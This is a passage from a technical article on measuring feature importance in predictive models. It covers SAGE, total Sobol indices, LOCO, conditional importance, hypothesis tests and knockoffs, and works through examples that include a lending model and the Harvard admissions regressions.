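The averages are 0.5 for income and 1.5 for loan size, which add up to her output of 2. With more features, there is no need to list every order, because a feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it. For d features, the general formula is

φ(i) = (1/d) × Σ over sets S without i of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

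where v(S) is the value when only the features in S are known, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out feature i.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the value with all the features and the value with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
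- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The axioms do not determine which v to use, and they are less compelling for features than for players sharing money. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, report the objection that a weighted average over so many sets is hard to interpret because its size does not measure anything tangible, such as a percentage of variance explained. They add that forcing the scores to add up may be undesirable when features interact or are correlated.

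### From single predictions to SAGE

SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions, uses Shapley values in this way. To get a score for a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute values, because the signed ones tend to cancel. In the ReLU example, each feature's signed values average zero over the four types of borrower, while the absolute values average 0.5 for income and 1 for loan size. The average for loan size hides the difference between low earners (1.5) and high earners (0.5).

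Ewald and colleagues point out a more serious limitation, which is that these averages do not involve the true outcomes. In the invented town, income has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.1 in a model that predicts the true default rate for each income group. Another model predicts one of the same two rates, 5% or 25%, according to a coin flip recorded in each borrower's file. The coin flip also has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.1, even though it makes the predictions worse.

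Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which divides up a model's predictive performance instead of its predictions. The value of a set of features is the amount by which knowing them reduces the expected loss:

v(S) = E[L(Y, average prediction)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

Here f_S is the model's prediction using only the features in S. Under squared error, the SAGE value is 0.01 for income in the first model and −0.01 for the coin in the second. The sign is now useful, since a positive score means that the feature reduces the loss. Covert and colleagues prove that a feature's SAGE value equals the average of its signed Shapley values of the loss over all cases.

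Permutation importance would give the coin a score of about zero. SAGE differs because it averages the model's predictions over the possible flips before computing the loss, which removes the coin's influence and improves the predictions.

Because the score depends on the outcomes, errors in the data can change it. Covert and colleagues took a model of a bank's marketing calls and shifted the month by one in the test data. The month's SAGE value dropped well below its value in the validation data.

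### Marginal and conditional SAGE

A trained model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SAGE has to fill in the missing values, which it can do in two ways.

- Conditional SAGE draws the missing values from cases that resemble this one on the known features: f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Marginal SAGE draws them from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are: f_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

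Conditional and marginal SAGE agree when the features are independent, but in the invented town income and postcode are related. Suppose only the postcode is known for the model that predicts default from income alone. Conditional SAGE fills in incomes from the same postcode, so the average prediction is 9% for North and 21% for South. Marginal SAGE fills in incomes from the whole town, so the average is 15% for both.

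| Features available | Squared error, conditional | Squared error, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |
| Postcode | 0.1239 | 0.1275 |
| Income | 0.1175 | 0.1175 |
| Both | 0.1175 | 0.1175 |

In the conditional version, postcode reduces the error by 0.0036 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.0018, and income gets the other 0.0082. In the marginal version, income gets the full 0.0100 and postcode gets zero.

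Marginal SAGE is the better description of this model, which never uses postcode. Conditional SAGE can credit a feature that is irrelevant but correlated with a relevant one. But a marginal score of zero can be falsely reassuring. Covert and colleagues note that race may get zero even if the model depends on a correlated feature such as zip code. Like permutation importance, marginal SAGE can also evaluate the model on unrealistic combinations of values.

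Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional version but use the marginal version in their experiments, because the conditional distribution is hard to sample from. They regard this as a compromise and encourage work that would make it unnecessary.

An exact calculation is rarely feasible because the number of possible feature sets doubles with each extra feature. The German credit data have 20 features, which gives 1,048,576 sets. Covert and colleagues use random sampling instead.

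1. Pick a case and a random order of the features.
2. Start from the average prediction and record its loss.
3. Reveal the next feature in the order, fill in those still missing from a sample of other cases, and average the model's predictions.
4. Credit the feature with the fall in the loss, and continue until every feature has appeared.
5. Repeat with new cases and orders, and average each feature's credits.

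The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of repeats, so halving the standard error takes four times as many repeats. The procedure can stop once the largest standard error is below, say, 1% of the range of the scores. Covert and colleagues found that calculating the same values by explaining every case separately took 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model.

### Removing features and retraining

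One way to test a ranking is to remove the top features and measure how much accuracy falls. But a model can also fail on images with blanked-out pixels because it wasn't trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues therefore retrained the model on the altered images before measuring its accuracy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They found that many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

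Covert and colleagues also retrained models, using up to 5,000 random sets of features for each of five datasets. For each method, they measured the correlation between the sum of its scores for the features in a set and the performance of the model trained on that set. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. On images of handwritten digits, both were about 0.49. SAGE never led permutation importance by more than 0.003 and was slightly behind on the credit data, so this test does little to justify SAGE's extra computation.

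Scores from retraining the model without one feature at a time had a correlation of 0.978 on the bank data, but only 0.26 on the credit data and −0.45 on the digits. Neighbouring pixels in the digits carry much the same information, so removing one hardly affects a retrained model, and the scores are mostly noise.

The main objection to these tests is that retraining produces a different model. Suppose a lender's records contain income in two identical columns, and its model uses only one of them. A correct description of the model assigns all of income's importance to that column. If a tester removes the column and retrains, the new model will use the other one and lose no accuracy, so the correct description will appear wrong. With images, the shape of the blanked-out region may also carry information about the picture's content that the retrained model can use. Retraining is a better test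 of whether a ranking locates information in the data than of whether it describes the original model.

Sarpong and Commey still include retraining in their 2026 review of ways to evaluate attributions, though they report that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead check whether importance measures agree on which features deserve a score of zero, using simulated and real data and models that include forests, boosted trees and neural networks. In their framework, a feature deserves zero if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known, even if a particular model uses it.

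## Importance as a property of the population the data come from

A score of zero for a feature that the model uses makes sense if the analyst isn't interested in the model itself. A biologist who trains a model to predict a disease from gene activity wants to know which genes to study next, so she uses the model to learn about the process that produced the data. She would switch to a better model if she found one, and she would not want her list of important genes to change just because she had switched.

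*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) uses the term "intrinsic" importance for a property of the population, and requires that its definition name no particular prediction algorithm. A sample can only estimate this importance, just as it can only estimate the average height of a country's adults. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, contrast it with extrinsic importance, which is a property of a fitted model. Their examples of extrinsic importance include impurity importance, permutation importance and connection weights.

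### Definition first

Reyero Lobo and colleagues make the strongest case for the population view. They complain that researchers tend to invent a procedure first and ask what it measures later, and they propose reversing that order. Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001, for example, but by their account nobody formally studied the quantity it estimates until 2022.

1. Define a quantity of the population that matches what the user means by importance.
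2. Choose a way to estimate it. Models enter at this step, along with their errors.
3. Attach a statistical guarantee, such as a limit on the rate of false discoveries.

When importance is defined as a property of the population, a model's faults cause error in the estimate of importance but don't change its definition. Two biologists with different models are then estimating the same number, so it makes sense to ask whose estimate is closer.

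Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that no single definition will suit everyone, but they ask every definition to meet one condition, which they call the minimal axiom. A feature's importance must be zero exactly when the feature and the outcome are conditionally independent given all the other features:

ψ(j) = 0 if and only if Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ

Here ψ(j) is the importance of feature j, the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Postcode should score zero in the invented town, because it adds nothing once income is known. Conditional SAGE gave it a score of 0.0018, which violates the axiom. In science, such a score could lead to a false discovery, and a laboratory could spend a year on a gene that is only correlated with the one that matters.

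The axiom also connects importance scores to variable selection, the search for the smallest set of features that makes the rest redundant. Statisticians already have many tests for conditional independence, which they can use with a score that satisfies the axiom.

One restriction of the approach is that no feature may be an exact function of the others. If a lender records income in both dollars and euros, neither column adds information beyond the other, so both would score zero.

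The other restriction concerns what the model predicts. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The best model under squared error predicts the average, so it does not use the second feature, and shuffling or replacing that feature gives a score of zero even though it carries information about the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases for numerical outcomes by assuming that the outcome is a function of the features plus independent noise. They argue that a model that predicts averages could not reveal anything more. That is fair for squared error, but a loss that evaluates the whole predicted distribution would detect the second feature.

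### The total Sobol index

The quantity that Reyero Lobo and colleagues examine most closely comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a system's inputs account for variation in its output. The total Sobol index is the predictive power lost when a feature is unavailable and all the others remain:

TSI(j) = E[L(Y, m₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, m(X))]

Here m(X) is the average outcome among all cases in the population with features X, and m₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ) is the average among all cases with the same values for every feature other than j. Under squared error these are the best possible predictions, which a trained model can only approximate. In the invented town, the lowest possible error is 0.1175 with both features and 0.1239 with postcode alone, so the index for income is the difference, 0.0064. The index for postcode is zero because the lowest possible error with income alone is also 0.1175.

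Under squared error, three procedures that look quite different all lead to this number. Income in the invented town shows how.

- Retraining without the feature. The new model has only postcode to go on, so its error is 0.0064 higher than before.
- Averaging the feature out. As in conditional SAGE, the analyst averages the full model's predictions over the incomes found in each postcode. The averages equal the retrained model's predictions, so the error is the same.
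- Replacing the feature conditionally. Each borrower receives the income of a random person from her own postcode. Since each postcode has an 80/20 mix of incomes, the replacement puts her in the other income group with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which moves her predicted risk by 0.2. The error rises by 0.32 × 0.2² = 0.0128, exactly twice the index.

The first two agree because of the law of total expectation. Among cases with the same values for every feature except j, the average outcome equals the average of the best predictions made from all the features, or m₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ) = E[m(X) | X₋ⱼ].

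The third needs one more step. Squared error splits into noise that nobody can predict and the squared distance from the best prediction. For any prediction g that has no information about the outcome beyond the features,

E[(Y − g)²] − E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(m(X) − g)²]

If g is the best prediction without feature j, the right-hand side is E[Var(m(X) | X₋ⱼ)], the average variance of the best prediction among cases with the same values for all other features. If g is the prediction after a conditional replacement, g and m(X) are two independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between them is twice their variance, so halving the rise in loss gives the index.

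Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) give the same variance formula in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. Reyero Lobo and colleagues write the formula with Y in place of m(X), which would wrongly add the noise to every feature's score, but their proof uses m(X).

Surveys of importance methods usually sort them by whether they retrain, average or replace, and some treat their scores as incomparable. But if the scores estimate the same quantity, it is reasonable to compare them and ask which method estimates it best. On the bicycle rental data, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that methods that estimate the total Sobol index produced similar values and rankings, though the scores from retraining varied more.

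### Two procedures for estimating it

Leave one covariate out (LOCO) is the retraining method, where "covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature. The analyst trains one model on all the features and another without the feature of interest, then subtracts the first model's loss on test data from the second's. This takes an extra model for every feature, so the 20 features of the German credit data require 21 models.

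Zhao and Williamson study a variant that needs less computation. It trains many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and a random subset of the features. For each case, the full prediction averages the small models that did not train on that case. The reduced prediction averages only those that were also trained without the feature being assessed. The same collection of small models can therefore be used for every feature.

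Conditional importance keeps the original model and replaces the feature's values with ones that are plausible given the other features. The hard part is producing those values.

1. Train a second model to predict the feature from the other features.
2. For each test case, compute the residual, which is the actual value minus the predicted one.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases, and add each one to the prediction for the case that receives it.
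4. Run the original model on the altered cases. The rise in loss is the conditional importance, and half of it estimates the total Sobol index.

Suppose we predict an income of 30,000 for one applicant from her other details, and she earns 34,000. We predict 90,000 for another applicant, and he earns 83,000. If we swap their residuals, her income becomes 23,000 (30,000 − 7,000) and his becomes 94,000 (90,000 + 4,000). An ordinary shuffle might have given her his income of 83,000, which would not fit her other details.

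Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, work out when this sampler is valid. The second model must become accurate as the data grow, and the feature must have the form

Xⱼ = ν(X₋ⱼ) + ε, with ε independent of X₋ⱼ

where ν is the average value of the feature given the others. In other words, the residuals must have the same distribution whatever the other features are. Features that jointly follow a normal distribution satisfy this, but Du and colleagues call the assumption restrictive in general.

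Incomes probably violate this assumption, since they are likely to vary more in rich districts than in poor ones. The sampler can also produce impossible values for yes-or-no features. Let 1 stand for a high income in the invented town and 0 for a low one. The prediction for anyone in North is 0.8, and a high earner in South has a residual of 0.8. If the sampler adds that residual to the prediction for a borrower in North, her income value becomes 1.6. An analyst would need a different sampler for such features, such as one that draws values from people in the same postcode.

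This approach avoids retraining the original model by training another model of how the features relate to each other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that these relationships are often simpler than those between the features and the outcome, for instance when the features all come from one measuring device. There may also be more data for training the second model. A lender, for example, has every application it ever received, but it knows the outcome only for loans that have run their course.

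The sampler can also supply several replacements for each case. If the analyst averages the model's predictions over n replacements before computing the loss, the rise in loss approaches (1 + 1/n) times the index. This limit is twice the index with one replacement and 1% above it with 100. Dividing the rise by 1 + 1/n corrects the overstatement.

### Recognising a useless feature

Both procedures need two models, but they respond differently when one is poor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that conditional importance is doubly robust, meaning that the score of a useless feature goes to zero as the data grow if either the predictive model or the sampler is good.

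Suppose postcode does not help predict default once income is known. If the predictive model ignores postcode, replacing it changes no predictions, however bad the replacements are. If the model wrongly relies on postcode but the sampler is correct, the altered records follow the same distribution as the real ones, because a borrower's real postcode is no more informative about her chance of default, given her income, than the replacement is. The model therefore has the same average loss on both sets of records.

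LOCO has no such protection. Under squared error, its expected score for a useless feature is

(excess error of the model without the feature) − (excess error of the model with it)

where the excess error is the mean squared distance from the best predictions. The score is zero only if the two errors cancel. There is no particular reason why they should, since they come from separate training runs with different numbers of features.

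For example, the lender's model that averages the default rates for income and postcode had an error of 0.1191, an excess of 0.0016, while the model trained on income alone had no excess. LOCO would give postcode a score of −0.0016, while conditional importance with a correct sampler would give it exactly zero.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also compare the biases for a useless feature when the relationship is linear and the features are normally distributed. LOCO's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, and that of conditional importance in proportion to 1/n². Ten times as much data would cut LOCO's bias by a factor of about 10 and that of conditional importance by about 100.

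They then ran a harder simulation with 50 correlated features, only five of which affected the outcome, through products that switched on and off. Conditional importance again did better than LOCO, whose scores for useless features varied more. However, the features were normally distributed, which suits the sampler. This objection applies less to their test on real breast cancer records, where they added an artificial feature that was a noisy function of the real ones. Methods based on the sampler gave it no importance.

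Double robustness applies only to useless features, so an analyst needs both a good model and a good sampler to estimate the importance of a useful one.

For LOCO, the difference between the two excess errors matters for useful features too. Zhao and Williamson prove that under squared error it is exactly the gap between importance in the fitted models and importance in the population. The gap becomes negligible if the typical distance between each model's predictions and the best predictions shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). In their simulations, the two kinds of importance agreed most closely when the learning algorithm suited the process that generated the data. On HIV data, where the task was to predict how sensitive a virus is to an antibody, both approaches placed the same three groups of features among the highest ranked.

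### Three scores for the same feature

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two features and some noise, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise. The features are normal with a correlation of 0.9, the noise is independent of them, and all three have a variance of 1. The analyst knows the true formula, so a badly fitted model can't distort the scores. The prediction is X₁ + X₂, and its mean squared error is 1, which comes entirely from the noise.

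| What happens to X₁ | Squared error | Rise | Name of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | | |
| Its values are in random order | 3.00 | 2.00 | Permutation importance |
| A random value that fits X₂ replaces it | 1.38 | 0.38 | Conditional importance |
| It is missing, and the best prediction uses X₂ alone | 1.19 | 0.19 | Total Sobol index |

After a shuffle, the old and new values of X₁ are independent, each with a variance of 1, so their expected squared difference is 2. Given X₂, X₁ has an average of 0.9 × X₂ and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so two independent draws from that distribution have an expected squared difference of 0.38. Without X₁, the best prediction is 1.9 × X₂, which differs from the true average by X₁ − 0.9 × X₂, and this difference has a variance of 0.19.

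Permutation importance measures how much worse this formula's predictions would be if the values of X₁ were shuffled. It equals 2 whether or not the features are correlated. Conditional importance measures how much worse the same formula's predictions would be if each value of X₁ were replaced by one that is plausible given X₂, so it counts only what X₁ contributes beyond X₂. The total Sobol index measures how much explained variance a clinic would lose if it stopped measuring X₁ and switched to the best formula that uses only X₂. The share of variance explained would fall from 79.2% to 75.2%.

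X₂ also has an index of 0.19, by symmetry. But if the clinic stopped measuring both, the error would rise by 3.8, 20 times as much. Together the features matter a great deal, despite their small individual scores. Du and colleagues object more generally that the index treats information that features share as redundant, which is appropriate for deciding what to measure but not for describing which features carry the information.

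### The auditor's reply

People who study the model itself have a different objection, that the population view treats the model's mistakes as estimation error. An auditor wants to know what the deployed model uses, including those mistakes.

In the model that averages the rates for income and postcode, moving a borrower's record from North to South raises her predicted risk by six percentage points, whatever her income. Yet postcode's total Sobol index is zero, and so is its conditional importance if the sampler is correct. The double robustness that protects a biologist from a false discovery would lead the auditor to miss the model's faulty reliance on postcode. Permutation importance detects this reliance, because shuffling postcode raises the error from 0.1191 to 0.1209.

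Ewald and colleagues found a similar fault in a linear model that they trained on simulated data. Two of the features were almost identical and had nothing to do with the outcome, but the model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel on ordinary data, and the model explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. When one of the features was shuffled, the parts no longer cancelled and the term affected the predictions. A scientist studying the outcome would be right to call both features irrelevant, but an engineer using the model would want to know about the term in case a sensor measuring one of them failed.

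*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the term "model reliance" instead of "importance" to make clear that the measure is how much a prediction model depends on a feature for its accuracy. Model reliance is the model's loss after scrambling the feature, divided by its original loss, so a value of 1 means no reliance and 2 means the loss doubles.

Another problem with LOCO for an auditor is that retraining produces a different model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that this objection is valid in practice, but say that most importance measures are ultimately meant to estimate a population quantity. They also expect a well-trained model to stop using useless features as its data grow. But the lender is assessing applicants with the model it has today, which may still use those features.

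Chen and colleagues side with the auditor in most cases. They tested explanations of a loan model by measuring how much applicants could change their predicted risk by setting their highest-scoring features to average values. They concluded that most applications of explainable AI aim to explain the model, so explanations should be true to it. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) points out that this conclusion reflects a value judgement, because choosing that test presupposes that the model is what matters. The criticism is fair, but an applicant who wants a loan has good reason to share that judgement.

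Fisher and colleagues applied their approach to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They wanted to know whether the score relied on race, sex or proxies for them. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they studied other models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

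## The demand for error rates: p-values and confidence intervals for importance

Every importance score comes from a limited number of cases, and another sample would give a different score. Many statisticians therefore hold that a ranking needs an error rate to count as a finding. Some feature always ranks first, even when none of them matters. In the coin-flip simulations by Strobl and colleagues, for example, impurity importance produced a ranking of five useless features. Readers can't tell whether a high score means anything unless they know how often chance alone would produce it.

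### Regression coefficients

Regression is the familiar case. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results to predict the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression predicts the logarithm of the odds in the same way, where the odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Statistical software usually prints several numbers next to each coefficient.

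- The standard error estimates how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample.
- The test statistic is the coefficient divided by its standard error.
- The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is "significant".
- The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the coefficient. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples.

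*Demographics of Harvard College Applicants* (2013), by Harvard's Office of Institutional Research, uses logistic regression to predict admission from race, income, ratings and other features. Three of the coefficients measure how much more, or less, a low income helps applicants of a given race than it helps white applicants. The office published only coefficients and p-values, but readers can calculate confidence intervals from them. For example, a coefficient of 0.184 with a p-value of 0.013 has a test statistic of 2.48, and therefore a standard error of about 0.074.

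| Low income combined with being | Coefficient | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | −0.236 | 0.318 | −0.70 to 0.23 |
| Asian | 0.184 | 0.013 | 0.04 to 0.33 |
| Hispanic | 0.126 | 0.160 | −0.05 to 0.30 |

The Native American coefficient is the largest of the three, but it is also the least certain because only about 1% of applicants were Native American. A ranking by size would put it first, even though its true value could be positive or negative.

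These calculations assume that the regression has the right form, that the cases are independent, and that the analyst did not choose the features by looking at the results.

### The Harvard admissions case

The coefficient of −0.418 from the Harvard lawsuit, for Asian applicants without low incomes, comes from the same regression. It multiplies the odds of admission by 0.66, which would lower a 10% chance of admission to 6.8%.

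The experts used different models and different applicants from the office, so this effect did not simply vanish when Harvard's expert added more variables. The office's figures come from a preliminary draft covering the classes of 2009 to 2016, while the experts analysed the classes of 2014 to 2019. Arcidiacono (2018), writing for the plaintiff in *Expert Report of Peter S. Arcidiacono*, found a significant penalty against Asian-American applicants. In *Report of David Card, Ph.D*, Card (2017) replied for Harvard to the original October 2017 version of that report, starting from Arcidiacono's model.

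| Model | Average effect of being Asian-American on the chance of admission | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono's model | −0.46 percentage points | yes |
| Without Harvard's overall rating | −0.58 | yes |
| Also without interactions involving race or gender | −0.53 | yes |
| With Card's additional variables | −0.14 | no |
| With a separate model for each year | −0.02 | no |

Card's additional variables include parents' occupations and details of the applicant's school and neighbourhood. The effects look small partly because they are averages over many applicants who had almost no chance of admission whatever their race. Arcidiacono illustrates the penalty with a man whose 25% chance of admission would rise to 36% if Harvard treated him as white. Card objects that such examples are selective. Among applicants who were not disadvantaged, Arcidiacono's coefficient was −0.367 for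 men but only −0.089 for women.

The experts disagreed mainly about which variables belong in the model. Arcidiacono argued that Harvard's "personal rating" of applicants was biased, in which case adjusting for it would hide some of the discrimination. Card argued that the rating contains information on applicants' qualities that is available nowhere else. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020) later reported that adjusting for the personal rating reduces the penalty by less than half.

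Card and Arcidiacono also drew opposite conclusions about unmeasured factors. Card expected White applicants to be stronger on them because they were stronger on the measured non-academic factors. Arcidiacono expected Asian-American applicants to be stronger because they were stronger on the measured factors that affect admission. Economists filed briefs on both sides, and the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) called Card's analyses "methodologically sound".

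A p-value cannot settle this argument, because it is calculated for a fixed list of variables. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that an effect is zero. Card's stronger evidence is that the estimate shrank by more than 70%.

### Shuffling the outcome

A random forest has no coefficients with textbook standard errors, but an analyst can simulate the importance scores that useless features would get. Altmann and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2010.

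1. Train the model and record each feature's importance score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases and leave the features alone. Nothing now predicts the outcome, except by luck.
3. Retrain the model and record the scores again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and retraining many times.
5. For each feature, compute p = (1 + number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles).

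If 4 of 999 shuffles give income a score at least as high as its real one, its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. This takes 1,000 rounds of training. An analyst can save time by fitting a curve to the scores from fewer shuffles, but then has to assume the curve's shape.

The method corrects for the bias towards features with many split points. A 20-category feature gets inflated impurity scores in the shuffled data too, so the inflation alone no longer makes its score in the real data stand out.

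The test's weakness is its null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject, which is that the outcome is unrelated to all the features together. In the invented town, the model that averages the default rates for income and postcode has a permutation importance of 0.0018 for postcode. With enough data, almost no shuffle would produce a score that high, so postcode would be significant even though it adds nothing once income is known. The p-value shows only that the score is too high for an outcome unrelated to any of the features, which is a much weaker claim than most users want to make.

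### Intervals from leaving a feature out

To find out whether a feature adds anything to the others, an analyst can put a confidence interval around its LOCO score, the rise in loss when the model is retrained without that feature. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) describes Lei and colleagues' original procedure. The analyst sets test cases aside, computes the difference in loss between the full and retrained models on each case, and averages the differences. The analyst can then calculate an interval from the standard error of that average, or apply a test that does not assume the differences are normally distributed.

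The null hypothesis is that the average difference between these two trained models is zero, though some versions use the median. The procedure needs independent test cases from the right population but assumes almost nothing about the models. It also requires training an extra model for each feature and keeping the test cases out of the training data.

In the invented town, the best model with income has an error 0.0064 lower than the best model with postcode alone. The difference varies a lot between borrowers, with a standard deviation of 0.056. If the average difference in a sample of 200 test loans were exactly 0.0064, the interval would run from −0.001 to 0.014, so the lender could not rule out that income is useless. With the same average across 1,000 test loans, the interval would run from 0.003 to 0.010.

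This interval describes the two trained models, which may differ from the best possible ones. For the lender's averaging model, postcode had a LOCO score of −0.0016, and with 10,000 test loans the interval would run from about −0.0021 to −0.0011. That is correct for these two models, but postcode's importance in the population is exactly zero. More test data would narrow the interval around a value that is wrong for the population.

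Cheng and Zheng want intervals for trained models without setting aside a test set. They build on LOCO-MP, which uses the same kind of ensemble as Zhao and Williamson. Each small model trains on a random subset of cases and features, called a "minipatch". Every borrower is left out of some minipatches, so every borrower can contribute a difference in loss, and the interval requires no further training.

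Small random subsets of features can produce a poor model when few features matter. If five of 500 features carry the signal and each minipatch has 20 features, 81% of the minipatches contain none of the five. LOCO-AdaMP therefore trains in rounds, sampling features uniformly at first and then with probabilities roughly proportional to their LOCO scores in the previous round.

This makes the statistics harder, because each borrower's record now influences which features later models receive, even models trained without that record. Cheng and Zheng prove that the influence is small enough for the intervals to reach their stated coverage as the data grow, provided that the small models' predictions are bounded and the ensemble's settings meet some mild conditions. In 100 simulated data sets with 200 cases each, adaptive sampling reduced prediction error, more so with 500 features than with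 50.

They also applied the method to gene activity in Alzheimer's disease and report that it predicted better and selected genes more stably than other methods. They also report that the selected genes are more plausible, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct list. The method handles only numerical outcomes, and its intervals apply only to ensembles trained in this way, so a lender could not use it to audit a model it already has.

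### When the true importance is zero

Other confidence intervals are for importance in the population. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, Williamson's group proved that, under squared error, the simple difference between the two models' losses gives a valid interval for the total Sobol index. The group later extended the result to other losses.

The usual interval fails when the true importance is zero, which is the case people most want to test. If a feature is useless, good models make nearly the same predictions with it as without it. The difference in loss is then close to zero for every borrower, and so is the standard error. The small difference that remains comes from the models' errors and does not follow a bell curve.

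For example, the averaging model gives postcode a weight of one half. If better training reduced that weight to 0.05, the average difference in loss would shrink from −0.0016 to −0.000016, a factor of 100, while its standard deviation would shrink by a factor of only about 10. The standard deviation approaches zero as the models improve, which violates the usual theory's assumption that it settles at a fixed nonzero value. The same problem affects conditional importance.

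*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) describes two remedies. One, from Williamson's group, is to fit the reduced model on separate data, so that the two losses no longer cancel case by case. This restores the variance but makes the test much less sensitive. If the lender in the invented town measured the loss with income on one half of its test loans and the loss without income on the other half, it would need about 68 times as many test loans to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

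The other remedy adds a small amount to the variance, with the amount shrinking as the data grow, and uses Chebyshev's inequality instead of the bell curve. The inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but an estimate must be 4.5 standard errors from zero to reach a p-value of 0.05, compared with 1.96 under the bell curve.

For neural networks, Horel and Giesecke worked out the distribution of a test statistic, the average squared gradient of the network's prediction with respect to a feature. Their null hypothesis is that changing the feature never changes the average outcome.

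1. Train a network on all the features.
2. Compute the gradient for each case, square it and average the results.
3. Compare the average with its theoretical distribution under the null hypothesis.

A square cannot be negative, so when the true gradient is zero, every error pushes the statistic upwards. Horel and Giesecke showed that, with enough data, the statistic follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions (the distributions of sums of squared bell-curve variables). The test needs only one trained network. However, the theory covers only networks with a single hidden layer and requires technical conditions on the data and the fit, so it does not justify p-values for the much deeper networks now in common use.

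### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence is useful for all continuous data, so a useful test needs assumptions about the distribution. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time whenever a feature is useless given the others, whatever the distribution, then it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time when the feature matters, however strong the effect and however large the sample.

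A continuous variable can encode information about other variables in its digits. Suppose a lender records income to a billionth of a cent, and the last few digits happen to encode each borrower's health. Adding health to any ordinary model based on income might then greatly improve its predictions of default, yet add nothing to a model that could decode those digits. No finite sample can rule out every such code, so a test that guards against all of them can never show that health matters.

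In practice, an analyst rules out such codes by assuming, for example, that default rates change smoothly with income. The problem is also much smaller when the other features take only a few values. In the invented town, income is either high or low, so the lender can compare North and South among borrowers with the same income.

Shah and Peters offered a test of their own, the generalised covariance measure.

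1. Predict the outcome from the other features, and keep the residuals.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the other features, and keep those residuals too.
3. Multiply the two residuals for each case, and test whether the products average zero.

The test is valid if both predictions become accurate quickly enough as the data grow. It misses some effects. For example, if the outcome depends on the square of a feature that is symmetric around zero, positive and negative products cancel, as signed gradients did.

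### Knockoffs

Another approach assumes that the analyst knows how the features relate to each other, but assumes nothing about how they relate to the outcome. Like conditional importance, it suits features that are easier to model than the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that it also suits experiments in which the experimenters control the features.

The conditional randomisation test uses this knowledge to replace a feature with random draws from its distribution given the others. It recomputes the importance score for each draw and compares these scores with the score from the real data. If the feature is useless given the others, its real values are another draw from the same distribution, so the p-value is exact for a sample of any size. But the original version retrains the model for every draw. With 999 draws, the 20 features of the German credit data would need about 20,000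 rounds of training. A faster version trains one model and evaluates it repeatedly on held-out data, which leaves less data for training.

Testing many features also creates many chances for false positives. If all 423 microRNA measurements in the bladder cancer data were useless, a 5% test would still flag about 21. Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the chance of even one false positive when the goal is to confirm a claim. For exploration, they consider it often enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected.

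Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without computing any p-values. The null hypothesis for each feature is that the feature is independent of the outcome given the other features.

1. Build a fake copy of every feature without looking at the outcome. The copies must be so similar to the originals that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.
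2. Train one model on the originals and copies together.
3. Subtract each copy's importance from its original's to get a score, W.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) is no more than the permitted rate.
5. Select the features with scores at or above t.

A useless feature is equally likely to appear more or less important than its copy, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features have large positive scores.

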